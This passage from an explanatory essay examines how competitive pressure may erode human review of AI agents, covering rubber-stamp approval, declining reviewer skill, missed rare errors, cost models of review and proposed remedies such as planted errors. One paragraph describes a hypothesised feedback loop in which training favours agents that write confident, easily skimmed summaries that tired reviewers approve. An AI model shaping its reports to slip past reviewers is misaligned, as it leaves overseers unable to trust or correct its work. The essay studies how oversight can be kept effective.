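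Sacks implicitly concedes part of the companies' argument, though, because an agreement among companies is joint action, and the companies complain that none of them can slow down alone. Antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products, so the companies may need some legal permission, even if they don't need a broad exemption. His point about liability is stronger, because liability gives each company its own reason for caution, within the limits already described. Europe will provide a test, since strict product liability there covers standalone software from December 9, 2026.

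Appeals from companies that are behind are better evidence of a trap than appeals from the leader, because a freeze would keep those companies behind. Employees of Meta, whose models trail the best ones, signed the July letter, but they don't speak for the company. If a company accepted a burdensome rule while it was behind, that would be even stronger evidence.

### Speed in war

Armed forces openly cite their adversaries' speed as a reason to automate. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned in its 2021 final report that without AI, people could not defend against attacks at machine speed. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have developed drones that steer themselves over the last stretch, usually toward a target that a person has chosen. Here an opponent's jamming clearly caused people to give up some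 control, whereas most of the business evidence does not show that competition had this effect.

But too little time for review is one of the five conditions, so these cases don't show that competition can override the conditions. A stronger test would be a decision that leaves time for review, such as which buildings to bomb the next day. If an army stopped approving each target because its enemy was choosing targets faster, competition would have removed review from decisions whose errors can kill many people and may go unnoticed for months. Axios reports that Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, compares the AI race to the Manhattan Project and fears that governments will tolerate catastrophic risks to avoid falling behind. His warning isn't evidence that governments have already done so.

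### Review in name only

A firm under pressure can also keep its reviewers but let them approve work with little checking. Surveys can't detect this, so it may be true of some of the 42% in VentureBeat's August survey.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell and colleagues, explains how this happens. The person overseeing an agent is often also its user, who wants the job finished. That person must follow the agent's plan, judge each step and foresee its consequences, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. After a long run of harmless requests, the person approves out of habit, which may partly explain why users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests.

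Reviewers' skill then declines as well. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as the system does more, yet are still expected to take over in the rare cases that are too hard for it. A lawyer who only approves an agent's drafts, for example, would slowly lose the skill to spot a bad one. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of declining skill and attention in several fields, but some of that evidence is preliminary or self-reported. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from reviewing an agent's work.

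Rarity alone makes errors harder to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for objects, much as airport staff screen bags. The participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the review rule, r would fall from 0.93 to 0.70, a large drop but still far from zero.

Fatigue, haste and lack of authority can weaken human review further. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, notes that reviewers may not dare to overrule a system that could turn out to be right. It also describes a test in which wrong suggestions from an AI significantly lowered the accuracy of 27 radiologists at all levels of experience. The EDPS uses "quasi-automation" for decisions that people formally make but in practice take from a machine, and recommends treating them as automated.

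Nominal review is easy to cut because it no longer saves more than it costs. In the supply contract example, the agent has a 10% error rate and an error costs $50,000, so review is worth $5,000 × r and costs $200. At an r of 0.5, it is worth $2,500. At 0.03, it is worth $150, and a manager who measured this correctly would save $50 per contract by ending it. The decision would look like ordinary cost-cutting, but competition may have lowered r years earlier by leading the firm to give each lawyer ten times as many contracts.

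A firm can lose less to errors even when its reviewer gets worse, if the agent improves enough. If each error costs $50,000, a firm whose agent makes errors in 10% of contracts and whose reviewer catches half of them expects to lose $2,500 per contract. If the agent's error rate falls to 1% and the reviewer stops catching anything, the expected loss falls to $500. Bainbridge's irony does the most harm when the remaining errors are the expensive ones. If they cost $500,000 each, the expected loss would be $5,000 per contract, twice what it was with the worse agent and the better reviewer.

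Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approval as a sign of success, training may favor agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, because tired users approve them. They present this as a risk and don't claim to have observed it.

### Whether better design restores review

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, some for developers and some for the firms that use agents:

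- Reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's.
- The agent groups related actions so that a person can check them together.
- The firm plants known errors in the agent's work and gives reviewers a break or retraining when they miss them.
- Reviewers change tasks often and regularly do the work without AI.
- The reviewer isn't someone who gains from a quick approval.

They don't test these remedies, but other researchers' experiments support two of them. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. Designs that made people think first, such as having them decide before seeing the suggestion, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. People liked those designs least. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. Short bursts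 of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped, and this is similar to planting errors. Both studies used short laboratory tasks, so they don't show whether a lawyer would stay alert for a year.

Planted errors also let a firm measure r. If a lawyer misses all 20 planted errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the lawyer catches fewer than about 14% of errors of that kind. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

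Good review design can be worth a high price when the stakes are large. Suppose a better design tripled the cost of reviewing a supply contract to $600 and raised r from 0.03 to 0.4. Review would then be worth $2,000, so the firm would gain $1,400 per contract instead of losing $50. No design would make review worthwhile for the redesigned refunds, because even a perfect reviewer would save only $6 per refund and costs $15.

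Competition can also discourage the remedies, since many of them take time. If waiting for a lawyer costs the firm an average of $3,000 per deal, as in the earlier example, even the better review would cost $3,600 and be worth only $2,000. The firm could still plant errors and rotate its reviewers, since neither slows it down much, but it would have little reason to let a lawyer think through each contract before seeing the agent's draft.
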